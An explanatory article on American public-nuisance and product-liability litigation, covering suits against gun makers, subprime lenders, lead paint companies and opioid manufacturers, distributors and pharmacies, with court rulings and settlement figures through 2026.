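The fifth exception makes the argument about intervening wrongdoers a fixed rule, so a victim of a deliberate shooting can't argue that a better safety device would have saved them. The second mainly helps victims sue shops, because the law defines "seller" to include importers, dealers and ammunition sellers but not manufacturers. A crime victim who wants to sue a manufacturer therefore usually needs the third, which lawyers call the predicate exception. Even extreme carelessness doesn't satisfy it. Earlier versions of the bill would have allowed suits for gross negligence or recklessness, but Congress dropped that provision.

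Courts then had to decide which statutes count. New York City relied on a general criminal nuisance law, which a federal appeals court ruled too broad in 2008. The court accepted statutes that expressly regulate guns or clearly concern their sale. Another federal appeals court rejected California's nuisance statutes the next year. Indiana's appeals court, however, ruled for Gary, partly because the city had also alleged violations of specific gun laws.

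Congress has also shielded the federal database of crime-gun traces from most civil suits. That made it harder for plaintiffs to identify the worst dealers, the evidence New York's judges had asked for in 2001.

### Sandy Hook and Mexico

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle. Families of nine victims sued the companies that made and sold the rifle. They relied on Connecticut's unfair trade practices law, which protects consumers and covers every kind of business. They argued that Bushmaster had marketed a military-style rifle for waging war and killing people, and that the gunman, who as a child had dreamed of joining the Army, was especially likely to respond to that marketing.

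In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that this law counted under the predicate exception. The majority reasoned that "applicable" means capable of being applied, and that states had long used consumer-protection law against dangerous advertising. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, so the case returned to the trial court and the families gained access to the company's files. In February 2022 four insurers of Remington, Bushmaster's parent company, paid $73 million to settle. The families also won the right to publish thousands of pages of internal documents.

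The case had unusual strengths. Police had the rifle, so its maker was not in doubt, and the alleged violation was in the company's own advertising. Remington had also gone bankrupt and sold off its businesses, so its insurers had less reason than a working gun maker to fear that a settlement would invite more suits. The weakest part was causation, because the gunman's mother had bought the rifle and the families would have had to show that marketing influenced him. The case settled before a jury could consider that question.

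Mexico tried the same exception on a much larger scale. In 2021 it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor for billions of dollars over violence by drug cartels. Mexico had only one legal gun store, and its government said that most of the guns police recovered at crime scenes came from the defendants. It alleged that the companies kept selling to dealers they knew supplied traffickers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartels. Since the companies had not smuggled guns themselves, Mexico argued that they had aided and abetted the dealers who broke the law.

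A federal appeals court accepted Mexico's claim that gun makers had aided illegal sales, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* summarizes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which held that a company aids a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants it to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the makers assisted, and a maker that fails to police its dealers is at most indifferent to what they do. The guns that appealed to cartels also sold well to law-abiding Americans.

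Because Mexico had not shown a violation, the justices never decided whether the makers' conduct was a proximate cause of cartel violence. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* and the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* come from opposite political directions, but both stress that the ruling left openings for later plaintiffs. The clearest opening is for a suit like the Sandy Hook families', in which the company itself broke the law.

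### What the states have done since

Some states have tried to create that opening. By 2025 about ten had followed New York's 2021 statute and written laws specifically about how gun companies sell and market their products, so that a violation would meet the predicate exception. In July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the industry's facial challenge to New York's law. Plaintiffs still have to prove that a violation caused their injury. Illinois passed its version in 2023, and in 2024 Chicago, twenty years after losing its first case, sued Glock over pistols that criminals can easily convert to fire automatically.

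Indiana's legislature gave gun companies immunity in 2001 and in 2015 backdated it to August 27, 1999, three days before the city of Gary sued, according to The Indiana Citizen. Gary's suit survived both laws. In 2024 lawmakers allowed only the state attorney general to bring such a case.

A trial judge refused to apply the state law to Gary's suit, which was already 25 years old, but in December 2025 the state appeals court ordered him to dismiss it. The appeals judges acknowledged that the result might seem unfair, but held that the legislature was entitled to block the suit. In May 2026 the Indiana Supreme Court declined, by four votes to one, to step in (Indiana Public Media, *Gary's 27-year lawsuit against gun industry dies with Indiana Supreme Court decision*, 2026). The law's sponsor said that companies should not answer for the independent crimes of others. Gary had persuaded the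 Indiana Supreme Court to reject that argument in 2003, but its suit never went to trial.

### Subprime loans

No legislature gave mortgage lenders comparable immunity, so the lending suits are a cleaner test of remoteness. In January 2008 Cleveland sued 21 banks and other firms, including an affiliate of the lender Ameriquest, for financing subprime loans, which are expensive home loans to people with weak credit. The city claimed public nuisance and sought lost property taxes and the cost of policing and demolishing abandoned houses.

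A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *City of Cleveland v. Ameriquest Mortgage Securities* (2010), applying Ohio law and the same *Holmes* test under which Cincinnati had won. The judges noted that the city's costs came directly from neglect, looting, arson and drug dealing in empty houses, rather than from the financing of loans. Homeowners might also have defaulted for other reasons, such as losing a job. The decision is hard to reconcile with Cincinnati's, and the main difference may be that the federal judges took seriously the question of how much of the harm each defendant had caused.

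Baltimore sued only one bank, Wells Fargo, and used a different law, the Fair Housing Act, which bans racial discrimination in home lending. The city alleged that the bank had steered Black borrowers into worse loans than white borrowers with similar credit. A judge dismissed the first version of the suit in January 2010 because Baltimore had tens of thousands of vacant houses, many of them empty long before the subprime boom, and Wells Fargo could have caused only a tiny fraction of the vacancies.

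Baltimore then narrowed its claim to specific houses that became vacant after Wells Fargo foreclosed on them. The city had records of individual loans that showed their terms, the borrowers' characteristics and what happened afterward. Its lawyers could therefore name addresses and argue that a particular borrower would have kept up payments on the terms the bank gave to similar white customers.

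Two former Wells Fargo loan officers, Beth Jacobson and Tony Paschal, described in sworn statements how employees targeted Black churches and referred to "ghetto loans." Statistics can show that two groups got different terms, but the bank could blame a gap on some credit factor missing from the data. That explanation was much harder to defend once its own former employees had described the practice. In April 2011 the judge let the narrower case go ahead.

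Memphis and its county, which had filed a similar suit, got past dismissal the following month. Baltimore and the Memphis plaintiffs both settled in 2012. Wells Fargo agreed to pay about $7.5 million in each settlement, mostly to help people buy homes. It also set a target of $425 million in new lending in the Memphis area, which would earn the bank money. Baltimore's deal came with a $175 million settlement between Wells Fargo and the US Justice Department, of which $125 million went to borrowers.

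Later cities had a harder time. Miami sued Bank of America and Wells Fargo on the same theory, and an appeals court let the case continue because the banks could have foreseen that discriminatory loans would lead to foreclosures and lower tax revenue. The US Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017). By five votes to three, it held that a city could sue under the Fair Housing Act for its own losses, but that foreseeability alone isn't enough for proximate cause. The Act requires the direct relation described in *Holmes*.

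Foreseeability is a weak limit because so much is foreseeable. A bank that makes a bad loan can foresee an empty house, lower prices next door, lost business at the corner shop and a smaller school budget. The direct-relation test ends liability early in this chain, but the justices didn't specify where. They sent the case back to the appeals court, which in 2019 allowed Miami's claim for lost taxes but not its claim for police and fire costs. Miami dropped the suit before the Supreme Court could review that decision, and the justices set the ruling aside.

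Oakland, California, got a clearer and worse result against Wells Fargo. Its statistical analyses tried to isolate how much tax revenue the bank's loans had cost it. In 2021 eleven federal appeals judges ruled unanimously that neither the city's lost taxes nor its extra spending was directly enough related to the loans. The city lost money only if a loan led to a default, the default to a foreclosure, and the foreclosure to a fall in property values, and many other things affect each step. After the ruling, cities in the western states covered by that court could still use good data to help show that loans caused their losses, but the data could not make the connection direct enough. Baltimore may have avoided a similar loss by settling when it did.

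### Why state attorneys general did better

Attorneys general sued over the same kinds of loans and collected far more. The lender Household agreed in 2002 to pay up to $484 million to borrowers across the country, and Ameriquest agreed to pay $325 million in 2006. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures, reached a $25 billion settlement with 49 states and the federal government.

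Because these officials were enforcing consumer-protection law, they could focus on whether the loans were unfair and did not have to prove that the loans led to vacant houses. In 2008, for example, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an order restricting foreclosures by the lender Fremont, without requiring the state to prove what Fremont had cost any city. The court agreed that loans were presumptively unfair if they combined a short, low introductory rate with other features that made borrowers likely to default once the rate rose unless they could refinance.

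The $25 billion overstates what the servicers gave up. Only about $5 billion was cash. Most of the rest was credit for reducing or refinancing loans, and the banks would probably have changed some of those loans anyway to avoid foreclosure. The settlement mainly addressed foreclosure abuses, such as employees signing documents without reading them, rather than the original lending. Even so, Ohio set aside $75 million of its share to demolish abandoned houses, and some of that went to Cleveland's county. The city had tried and failed in court to make the banks pay for the same kind of work.

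## Why did lead paint suits fail almost everywhere except California?

Baltimore got further than most cities against Wells Fargo because it could match a loan to an address. St. Louis also knew which homes it had paid to make safe from lead paint, but when it sued the makers of paint and pigment to recover the money, it couldn't identify who had made the paint in any of those homes. The Missouri Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of its suit for that reason in 2007. Payne and Nix (2019) recount the case in *Waking the Litigation Monster*, a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, which opposes such suits.

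The pigment in lead paint was usually white lead, a powdery lead compound. NL Industries used it in its own Dutch Boy paint and also sold it to other paint makers. A house from 1910 might have had a dozen coats of paint by 1978, when the United States banned lead paint. A laboratory can find the lead in those coats but can't tell which company made it. Old paint sheds dust, especially from windows and doors, and small children get the dust on their hands and swallow it, which can cause permanent brain damage.

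These claims mainly lacked traceability, but they were strong in most other respects. The victims were toddlers, nobody had committed a crime between the sale and the injury, and a few companies dominated the business. A historian who testified for Rhode Island estimated that four of them had 70% to 80% of the market for white lead mixed in oil in the 1930s and 1940s, according to the Rhode Island Superior Court's *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2007).

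### Splitting the bill by market share

Market-share liability, which makes each company pay damages in proportion to its share of sales, looks like an obvious solution. New York's judges had allowed it for the pregnancy drug DES and refused it for handguns. Suppose a court awards a poisoned child $1 million. Three surviving companies made 40%, 25% and 10% of the white lead on sale when the house was painted, and firms that no longer exist made the rest. The three companies would owe $400,000, $250,000 and $100,000, so the child would collect only $750,000.

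In this case, the largest company may be paying for harm caused by a rival's pigment. But across a thousand similar cases, its own pigment would have caused the harm in about 400, so paying 40% of every award costs it the same as paying 400 awards in full.

This works only if the market shares are accurate and every company's product is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that painters painted the house in 1910, 1930 and 1950, while the largest company's share fell from 60% to 40% to 10%. Its fair payment could be anything from $100,000 to $600,000, depending on which layer the child swallowed.

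The Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to assign liability by market share in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997) because the paint could have been applied at any time over more than a century, during which companies had entered and left the business. Pigments also differed in how easily the body absorbed them, so a company's sales were a poor measure of the harm it had done.

In a variation on this argument, St. Louis claimed that a company had contributed to the hazard if it had marketed and sold lead paint throughout the city. A majority of the Missouri judges replied that this showed only that the company's paint might have been in the homes, and that the company actually responsible could escape liability while others paid too much. The three dissenting judges saw lead paint as one poison with many sources and thought each company should pay its fair share of the cleanup.

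### Wisconsin's risk-contribution rule

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled differently in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005). Steven Thomas had lead poisoning and had lived as a small child in Milwaukee houses built in 1900 and 1905. The court voted four to two to let him sue the pigment makers under risk contribution, a rule it had first adopted for the drug DES.

Under this rule the plaintiff must still prove that white lead caused the injury and that the defendant wrongly made or marketed white lead while the house was standing, but doesn't have to prove whose white lead it was. A company can avoid liability by showing that its pigment could not have reached the house, because it wasn't selling white lead at the time or in that area. The jury divides the damages among the companies that can't show this, and may consider how careful each one was as well as how much it sold. In the example above,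 the three surviving companies would also have to cover the missing $250,000.

The judges reasoned that every maker had added to the risk, so the makers, rather than the child, should bear the uncertainty. They thought the chemical differences that had troubled Pennsylvania's judges mattered little because all the versions were toxic.

By 2021, sixteen years after *Thomas*, the rule had not produced a plaintiffs' verdict that survived appeal. Thomas himself lost in 2007, when a Milwaukee jury sided with the companies. The legislature restricted the rule in 2011 and later tried to apply the restriction to pending cases, but a federal appeals court blocked that in 2014. In 2019 a federal jury awarded $2 million each to three young men whom lead had poisoned as children. An appeals court threw out all three verdicts in 2021, ruling that the trial judge had interpreted Wisconsin law too broadly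 in the plaintiffs' favor.

### Rhode Island wins a verdict and loses it

Governments hoped that suing for public nuisance would let them avoid the identification problem. They argued that the nuisance was all the lead paint in a state combined, so they only had to show that a company had contributed substantially to the total.

Rhode Island sued in 1999, and the first trial, in 2002, ended in a hung jury. In the second, which began in November 2005, the judge threw out the state's claim for its past costs because its witnesses couldn't separate spending on lead pigment from spending on lead from other sources. That left only the state's demand that the companies clean up the paint.

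At the Rhode Island trial, the companies called no witnesses. The judge told jurors that they didn't need to find that any company's pigment was in any particular building. In February 2006, after eight days of deliberation, the jury found that the lead pigment on buildings throughout the state was a public nuisance, that Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and Millennium Holdings had substantially contributed to it, and that the three should clean it up. The jury cleared a fourth company, Atlantic Richfield. Goodwin's *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State’s Public Nuisance Claim* (2008) gives an estimated cleanup cost of $2.4 billion.

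According to Claims Journal's *Paint Makers’ Liability Setback in R.I. Offset by Wins in Other States* (2007), campaigners expected many similar victories. Instead, Missouri's and New Jersey's highest courts ruled for the industry within three days of each other in June 2007, and the Rhode Island Supreme Court overturned the verdict 4–0 in July 2008. The New Jersey and Rhode Island judges relied on three main grounds, though they didn't agree on all of them.

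The Rhode Island judges held that a public right is a right to something people share, such as air, water or a public road. Under that definition, a child poisoned at home suffers a private injury, and the injuries remain private even when thousands of children are poisoned. New Jersey's judges didn't rely on this point because their legislature had already declared lead paint in buildings a public nuisance.

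The Rhode Island judges also held that a defendant is liable for a nuisance only if it controls the source of the harm when the damage occurs. A court that finds a nuisance normally orders someone to end it, and a pigment maker has no control over the walls of other people's houses. New Jersey's judges held that the property owner creates the nuisance by letting the paint deteriorate. They worried that otherwise companies would be liable for ordinary household products that buyers had failed to maintain.

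The control requirement is less settled than this suggests. In the 1980s, New York courts held chemical companies responsible for waste they had dumped years earlier on land they no longer controlled. Payne and Nix reply that those companies at least controlled the waste when they arranged to dump it, whereas a paint maker sells its product to customers who decide where to use it. That distinction is real but much less persuasive if the maker told customers where to use the paint.

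Both states had passed laws requiring property owners to deal with lead hazards, and both courts read those laws as the legislature's decision about who should pay. The Rhode Island court noted that the state could still seek court orders and fines against landlords, and that manufacturers could still face product liability suits.

Neither remedy was much use. A product liability suit again raises the question of whose paint it was. As for landlords, two dissenting judges in New Jersey observed that people with money had removed their lead paint long ago, and that most of what remained was in poor neighborhoods where neither the owners nor the towns could afford the work. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislative findings* put the cost of meeting the state's standards in the 1990s at $7,000 to $15,000 for each rental unit. The landlord laws may well show what the legislatures intended,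 but they didn't provide money for the work.

### What California asked for instead

Santa Clara County's suit began in 2000 and grew to include ten California cities and counties. In 2006 an appeals court revived their public nuisance claim, which a judge had dismissed, but required the governments to prove that each company had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing that this was dangerous. Selling lead paint or failing to warn about it wouldn't be enough.

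A judge heard the case without a jury in 2013 and ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra to pay $1.15 billion into a cleanup fund. ConAgra, a food company, was sued as the successor to Fuller, a West Coast paint maker. The judge cleared Atlantic Richfield and DuPont.

On appeal, the companies made the usual objection that nobody had shown their paint to be in any particular home. The California Court of Appeal answered in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017) that what the companies had done wrong was to promote lead paint. If an advertisement persuaded a family to use lead paint in a nursery, it had helped to create the hazard even if the family bought another company's brand. The governments therefore had to show only that the promotion had put lead paint on walls, not whose paint it was.

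Evidence that paint makers knew white lead was dangerous went back to at least 1900, when Sherwin-Williams's own staff magazine called it "a deadly cumulative poison" and noted that it crumbled off painted surfaces. In 1910 Congress considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on white lead, and the paint makers' lawyer objected that the label would frighten customers. In the 1930s the Lead Industries Association, a trade group that included all three companies, told its members that paint on toys, cradles and woodwork was poisoning children. At a 1937 conference, the association's head asked attendees not to talk about what they had heard.

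NL Industries published a children's paint book in 1929 in which the Dutch Boy helps children paint their playroom with white lead. In a 1931 brochure, Fuller told customers to use its lead paint indoors. The trade association's joint campaign persuaded window and door manufacturers to put labels recommending white lead on 20 million of their products. Windows and doors were the surfaces that shed the most dust.

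The appeal judges disregarded many of the hundreds of advertisements the governments offered because these recommended lead paint only for exteriors, didn't say which paint they meant, or came from shops with no proven link to Sherwin-Williams. The case that the company had promoted lead paint for interiors then rested on two newspaper advertisements from 1904 and its funding of the joint campaign from 1937 to 1941. That was still enough, because California law treats something as a cause if its contribution was "more than negligible or theoretical."

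After the three companies lost the argument about identification, the judge made each of them liable for the whole $1.15 billion award. Sherwin-Williams's statistician had calculated that the company supplied 6,732 of the 217,784 tons of lead that California used between 1894 and 2009, or about 3%. If the court had divided the award by that share, the company would have owed roughly $35 million. The appeal judges thought the figure was of little use for estimating shares of house paint, since most lead went into other things. Nobody had offered a better way to divide the harm, so the governments could have collected the full amount from any one of the companies.

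The theory also raises a free-speech question, because it makes companies liable for what they said. Cory Andrews of the Washington Legal Foundation argues in *Public Nuisance & the First Amendment* (2026) that a vague nuisance standard lets courts punish advertising for a lawful product. The California judges held that the constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, and that anyone who recommends a paint for bedrooms implies that it is safe there. This is a good answer if the company knew the paint was unsafe but a weaker one if it advertised in good faith, which is one reason the knowledge requirement matters so much.

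### From $1.15 billion to $305 million

The award covered homes built up to 1980, but the governments had no evidence that any of the three companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950. The appeal judges were willing to infer that advertising had increased the use of lead paint while the ads ran, but not for another thirty years afterward. They excluded homes built after 1950 and sent the case back for a new calculation.

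The California Supreme Court refused to hear the companies' appeal in February 2018, as Neltner (2017) notes in an update to *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals*. The companies also backed a ballot measure that would have overturned the ruling and paid for cleanup with $2 billion in public bonds, but withdrew it that June. In September the trial judge cut the fund to $409 million. The US Supreme Court denied ConAgra's petition the next month. In July 2019 the three companies settled for $305 million, a little over a quarter of the original award.

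The settlement comes to roughly $200 for each home built before 1950, based on county figures in the appeal ruling that add up to about 1.5 million such homes. Many of those homes need no work, and the judge's plan called for replacing windows and doors painted with lead and sealing most other surfaces rather than stripping every wall. Even so, $200 is a small fraction of what Rhode Island's legislature thought it cost to make one apartment safe.

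### Was it the evidence or the law?

The Rhode Island jury had seen much of the same evidence as the California court, including the joint advertising campaign, and two of the three companies were the same. The law review article *Getting the Lead Out* quotes the state's lawyer telling jurors in closing that the companies knew their pigment killed children "and they chose to sell it anyway." Better documents wouldn't have saved the verdict, because the Rhode Island Supreme Court's objections didn't concern what the companies knew. Even a company that had knowingly advertised lead paint for nurseries would have had no control over those nurseries fifty years later.

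California's law differed on both points that defeated Rhode Island's suit. A defendant in California can be liable for helping to create a nuisance even if it cannot now end it. The state's civil code defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The appeal judges also called housing a shared resource, much like water or electricity. That comparison is strained, since nobody has a right to enter a neighbor's home, but the code's wording gave them a firmer basis for finding a public nuisance than judges had in Rhode Island. California also had a law requiring owners to deal with lead hazards. Its judges took that law as a sign that the legislature was serious about lead, while New Jersey's judges had taken a similar law as a reason not to hold the makers liable.

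Favorable law was not enough to win these suits. Wisconsin's courts let Milwaukee bring a nuisance claim against NL Industries, but in 2007 a jury decided for the company. California's governments had the advantage of trying their case to a judge, and the companies argued unsuccessfully on appeal that they should have had a jury.

The evidence did affect which companies paid and how much. Atlantic Richfield avoided liability in California mainly because little evidence connected its predecessors to the ten cities and counties. ConAgra left the Rhode Island case before trial because none of Fuller's paint was in the state. The California governments lost about $740 million because they had no advertisements from after 1950.

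## How did opioid suits yield tens of billions while losing in high courts?

People addicted to OxyContin lost their lawsuits even though, unlike lead paint plaintiffs, they could often say whose product had harmed them. OxyContin was a branded prescription drug from a single maker, Purdue Pharma.

OxyContin is a slow-release form of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller about twice as strong as morphine. Jackie Renee Burton, a 28-year-old from Ohio, died of an OxyContin overdose in April 1999. Her representatives were apparently the first to sue, two years later, and they dropped the case after eighteen months. Engstrom and Rabin count at least 5,000 plaintiffs and 1,400 private suits in this first wave, which lasted until 2013.

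Purdue had several good defenses:

- The FDA had approved the drug, which made it hard to argue that the design was defective.
- A drug maker generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. Patients who said Purdue had misled their doctors also had to show that a better warning would have changed the prescription, and some doctors testified that it wouldn't have.
- Many plaintiffs had taken several painkillers at once, so it was hard to blame any one company.
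- Some courts don't let people recover for injuries that result from their own crimes, and many plaintiffs admitted abusing narcotics.

Purdue also attacked the plaintiffs personally. In one case, its brief to the Ohio Supreme Court began by calling the woman suing "a convicted felon." In December 2003 it issued a press release headed "65-0", meaning that 65 cases had been dismissed without Purdue paying anything.

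One law firm did get money from Purdue, which paid $75 million in 2007 to settle the claims of about 5,000 people, an average of $15,000 each before legal fees. Paul Hanly, one of their lawyers, credited a federal criminal investigation already pressuring Purdue and the two dozen lawyers and staff his firm had assigned to the work. The terms were confidential, so other victims' lawyers learned little from the settlement.

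Governments did only slightly better at first. West Virginia settled with Purdue for $10 million in 2004, and 26 other states and the District of Columbia shared $19.5 million in 2007. OxyContin was bringing in almost $3 billion a year by 2009, and at that rate $19.5 million was less than three days' revenue. Kentucky got $24 million in 2015 but had to destroy its copies of Purdue's documents.

### Suing the whole supply chain

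In 2014 states and local governments began a second wave of suits, this time against many companies besides Purdue, which had made only about 3% of the opioids prescribed from 2006 to 2012. (Counting prescriptions probably understates Purdue's role, since the strongest OxyContin pill held eight times as much oxycodone as the strongest Percocet.) The governments sued other manufacturers, including Johnson & Johnson and Teva; the wholesalers McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), which together distribute about 85% of the country's drugs; and pharmacy chains such as CVS, Walgreens and Walmart.

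Cities, counties, tribes and hospitals brought about 2,700 of these suits in federal court. In December 2017 the federal panel that groups related cases sent them to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland, Ohio, one of the hardest-hit states. State attorneys general mostly stayed in their own courts, because defendants can't force a state into federal court when it sues on its residents' behalf. By 2019 every state except Nebraska had sued.

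The case against the manufacturers was based on their marketing. Purdue had admitted in 2007 that it trained sales staff to tell doctors OxyContin was less addictive than rival drugs, and a 1998 promotional video put the addiction rate among patients at "much less than 1%." In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty a second time, to paying kickbacks to doctors and misleading regulators about its efforts to prevent abuse, according to NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* (2026).

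Wholesalers and pharmacies had done much less advertising, so governments relied on a federal law, the Controlled Substances Act. It requires wholesalers to watch for orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Manufacturers and wholesalers also report their shipments to the agency, which keeps a database tracking the pills from factory to pharmacy. The part of the database made public in 2019 covered 76 billion pills over seven years. Walgreens handled about 13 billion opioid pills in that time. Bloomberg (2025) summarizes local governments' claim that wholesalers delivered more than 127 million painkillers from 2006 to 2014 to Cabell County, West Virginia, which has fewer than 100,000 people. That is over 1,200 pills for every resident.

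The opioid data could identify both the company and the pharmacy, and a wholesaler that failed to flag an absurdly large order had arguably broken a federal rule. Cities that sued gun makers had nothing comparable to rely on.

Shipment records don't show who took the pills or what happened to those people. By 2016 illegally made fentanyl was the leading cause of overdose deaths, so defendants could blame street dealers as well as the doctors who wrote the prescriptions. Governments answered that the pills had created the addiction. The American Society of Addiction Medicine estimates that four in five heroin users started on prescription painkillers. That supports the link, but to divide the blame, a court would also need to know how many people who took the pills went on to heroin.

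### What the courts decided

Few of the suits reached trial, and the results were mixed:

| Plaintiff | At trial | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 2019: judge orders Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million | 2021: state's high court reverses |
| Two New York counties and the state | 2021: jury finds Teva liable | Teva settles |
| Two Ohio counties | 2021: jury finds CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable; judge later orders about $650 million | Judgment falls after the state's high court rules in December 2024 |
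| San Francisco | 2022: judge finds Walgreens liable | Walgreens settles for $230 million |
| Cabell County and Huntington, West Virginia | 2022: judge clears three wholesalers | 2025: federal appeals court revives the case |
| Baltimore | 2024: jury awards $266 million against two wholesalers | 2026: state's high court vacates the award |

Plaintiffs won five of these six trials, but the only winners that clearly got paid were those whose opponents settled. None of the three money judgments survived in a state's highest court.

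The high courts had different reasons. Maryland's judges interpreted judge-made nuisance law and Oklahoma's a general nuisance statute, while Ohio's applied a law written to block such claims. After Cincinnati's victory over the gun makers in 2002, Ohio's legislature amended its product liability law, then amended it again to name public nuisance claims over the sale or marketing of a product. The Ohio judges held that the amended law covered the counties' claims against the pharmacies. Goldberg, a lawyer who works for manufacturers, sees the ruling as further evidence that the nuisance theory doesn't suit products. The law firm Dechert (2024), which also defends companies, more cautiously noted that the decision rested mainly on specific statutory language. Dechert is probably right, since a ruling about Ohio's statute has little bearing on states without a similar one.

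The Maryland decision is worse for plaintiffs because it has no such limit. Mealey's *Maryland Supreme Court Holds Opioid Claims Do Not Constitute Public Nuisance* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the state's high court, answering a federal judge's question, held that dispensing controlled drugs under license, or running the insurance plans that cover them, can never be a public nuisance. Baltimore had passed up national settlements to try its own case, and The Baltimore Banner said the decision might call that strategy into question. The next month the court threw out the city's award, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026).

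West Virginia law may turn out differently. Trial judge David Faber had ruled that state nuisance law didn't cover the sale of prescription drugs and that the wholesalers had met their duty to report suspicious orders. The federal appeals court asked West Virginia's high court about the first point, but in May 2025 the state judges declined to answer because the facts were in dispute, as Dechert recounts. The appeals court then decided the question itself, and in October 2025 it reversed Faber on both points. It held that distributing opioids can be a public nuisance if it unreasonably harms an indefinite number of people, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Tort* (2025). It also found that the companies had repeatedly shipped orders above their own thresholds for suspicion without telling the government. For example, Carrier Management (2025) reports that Cencora filled 775 potentially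 suspicious orders from a single Cabell County pharmacy over five years.

The county and city want $2.5 billion. Mealey's *Parties Say Other Side In Public Nuisance Opioid Case Gets 4th Circuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 they and the wholesalers were still arguing in the trial court about what the appeals ruling meant.

### What the companies agreed to pay

The headline amounts of the largest settlements with state and local governments are:

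| Company | Amount |
|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and Cencora | up to $21 billion |
| Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family | at least $7.4 billion |
| Walgreens | up to $5.7 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson | up to $5 billion |
| CVS | up to $5 billion |
| Teva | up to $4.25 billion |
| Walmart | up to $3.1 billion |
| Allergan | up to $2.4 billion |
| Kroger | about $1.4 billion |
| Albertsons | $773 million, not yet final |

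The Associated Press (2026) put the total at $57.8 billion in May 2026, based on the Opioid Settlement Tracker's count. That was before Albertsons' October deal with a group of states (Davidson, *Texas part of $773M opioid settlement with Albertsons*, 2026). Since then, Walmart has also settled with the US Justice Department for $50 million (Law360, *Walmart Pays $50M To End DOJ's Suit Over Opioid Crisis*), and CVS has settled for $315 million (Richer, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). If the May count included none of these, the total is now about $59 billion.

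That is the largest sum any American campaign has won since tobacco, but it is small compared with the harm. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2017 that the opioid crisis cost more than $500 billion a year, so the settlements would cover about 12% of one year's cost. Purdue's settlement runs for 15 years and the wholesalers' for 18, so both are worth considerably less than their face value. Governments did learn from the tobacco settlement, and most of the agreements require them to spend the money on the epidemic.

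### Why pay when the appeals were going well?

The suits yielded so much partly because the biggest payers settled before plaintiffs had lost most of their high-court appeals. Johnson & Johnson and the wholesalers announced their national settlement in July 2021, four months before the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the judgment against Johnson & Johnson. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart settled in late 2022, soon after Judge Polster ordered them to pay the two Ohio counties and two years before Ohio's high court ruled. When these companies signed, at most one state high court had rejected an opioid nuisance claim. They might have held out for lower amounts had they known how courts would rule in Ohio and Maryland.

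The companies still couldn't have counted on winning everywhere. Each state's highest court has final authority only over its own state's law, so a company could win in Oklahoma and then lose on the same facts in West Virginia. Nine awards as large as the one Cabell County and Huntington are seeking would total $22.5 billion, more than the wholesalers agreed to pay nationwide. With thousands of suits pending, a company that expected to win 90 percent of them would still have expected to lose hundreds.

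The companies also wanted to end the litigation. If they settled with every government already suing, they would still face suits from those that hadn't yet sued. In October 2019, several companies paid two Ohio counties $260 million shortly before what would have been the first trial in Polster's court, but thousands of other suits remained. Polster had pushed for a general settlement from the start, and in September 2019 he had approved an unusual "negotiation class" that would have let the country's cities and counties vote on any deal as a group. A federal appeals court rejected it in September 2020 because the rules on class actions didn't allow it.

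The companies instead paid to be released from claims through settlements with the states. An attorney general would sign for the state and urge its cities and counties to join. Some of the money depended on how many did, which is one reason so many of the headline figures are given as "up to" an amount. Joining meant giving up the right to sue. The West Virginia communities refused because they hoped to recover more, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

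This wish for a final release probably explains the settlements better than the risk of any single verdict does. Purdue beat individual patients one at a time for years and could have continued. But a wholesaler facing 2,700 government suits, each using the same federal data, was unlikely to deter the next plaintiff by winning the current case. Cigarette makers had reached a similar point in 1998.

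The nuisance rulings haven't ended the payments either. Albertsons settled seven months after the Maryland decision. CVS's $315 million settlement ended a suit accusing it of violating the Controlled Substances Act by filling illegitimate prescriptions, including ones from known "pill mills". The limits of state nuisance law are no defense to that claim. CVS denied wrongdoing.

### Purdue's bankruptcy

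Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which halted the lawsuits against it. In bankruptcy, a company proposes a plan to divide what it has among everyone with a claim against it, and the court's approval of that plan wipes out those claims. But much of Purdue's money was already gone. An audit found that the company had paid members of the Sackler family $10.7 billion between 2008 and 2018, though nearly half of that went to taxes they paid on its behalf.

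Under the 2021 plan, the Sacklers would contribute billions of dollars, an offer that eventually rose to as much as $6 billion. In return, nobody could sue them over opioids, including people who had voted against the plan, even though none of the family had filed for bankruptcy. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the plan 5–4, holding that bankruptcy law doesn't let a judge cancel claims against people who aren't bankrupt unless the claimants agree. The dissenting justices warned that victims would lose their compensation because of the ruling.

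The replacement plan raised the total. It took effect on May 1, 2026, and requires at least $6.5 billion from the Sacklers. Anyone who refuses the money can still sue them. Purdue has dissolved, and its business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, which has a board appointed by the states and will sell overdose and addiction treatments at or below cost. Unlike the 2015 Kentucky settlement, the plan also makes 30 million company documents public.

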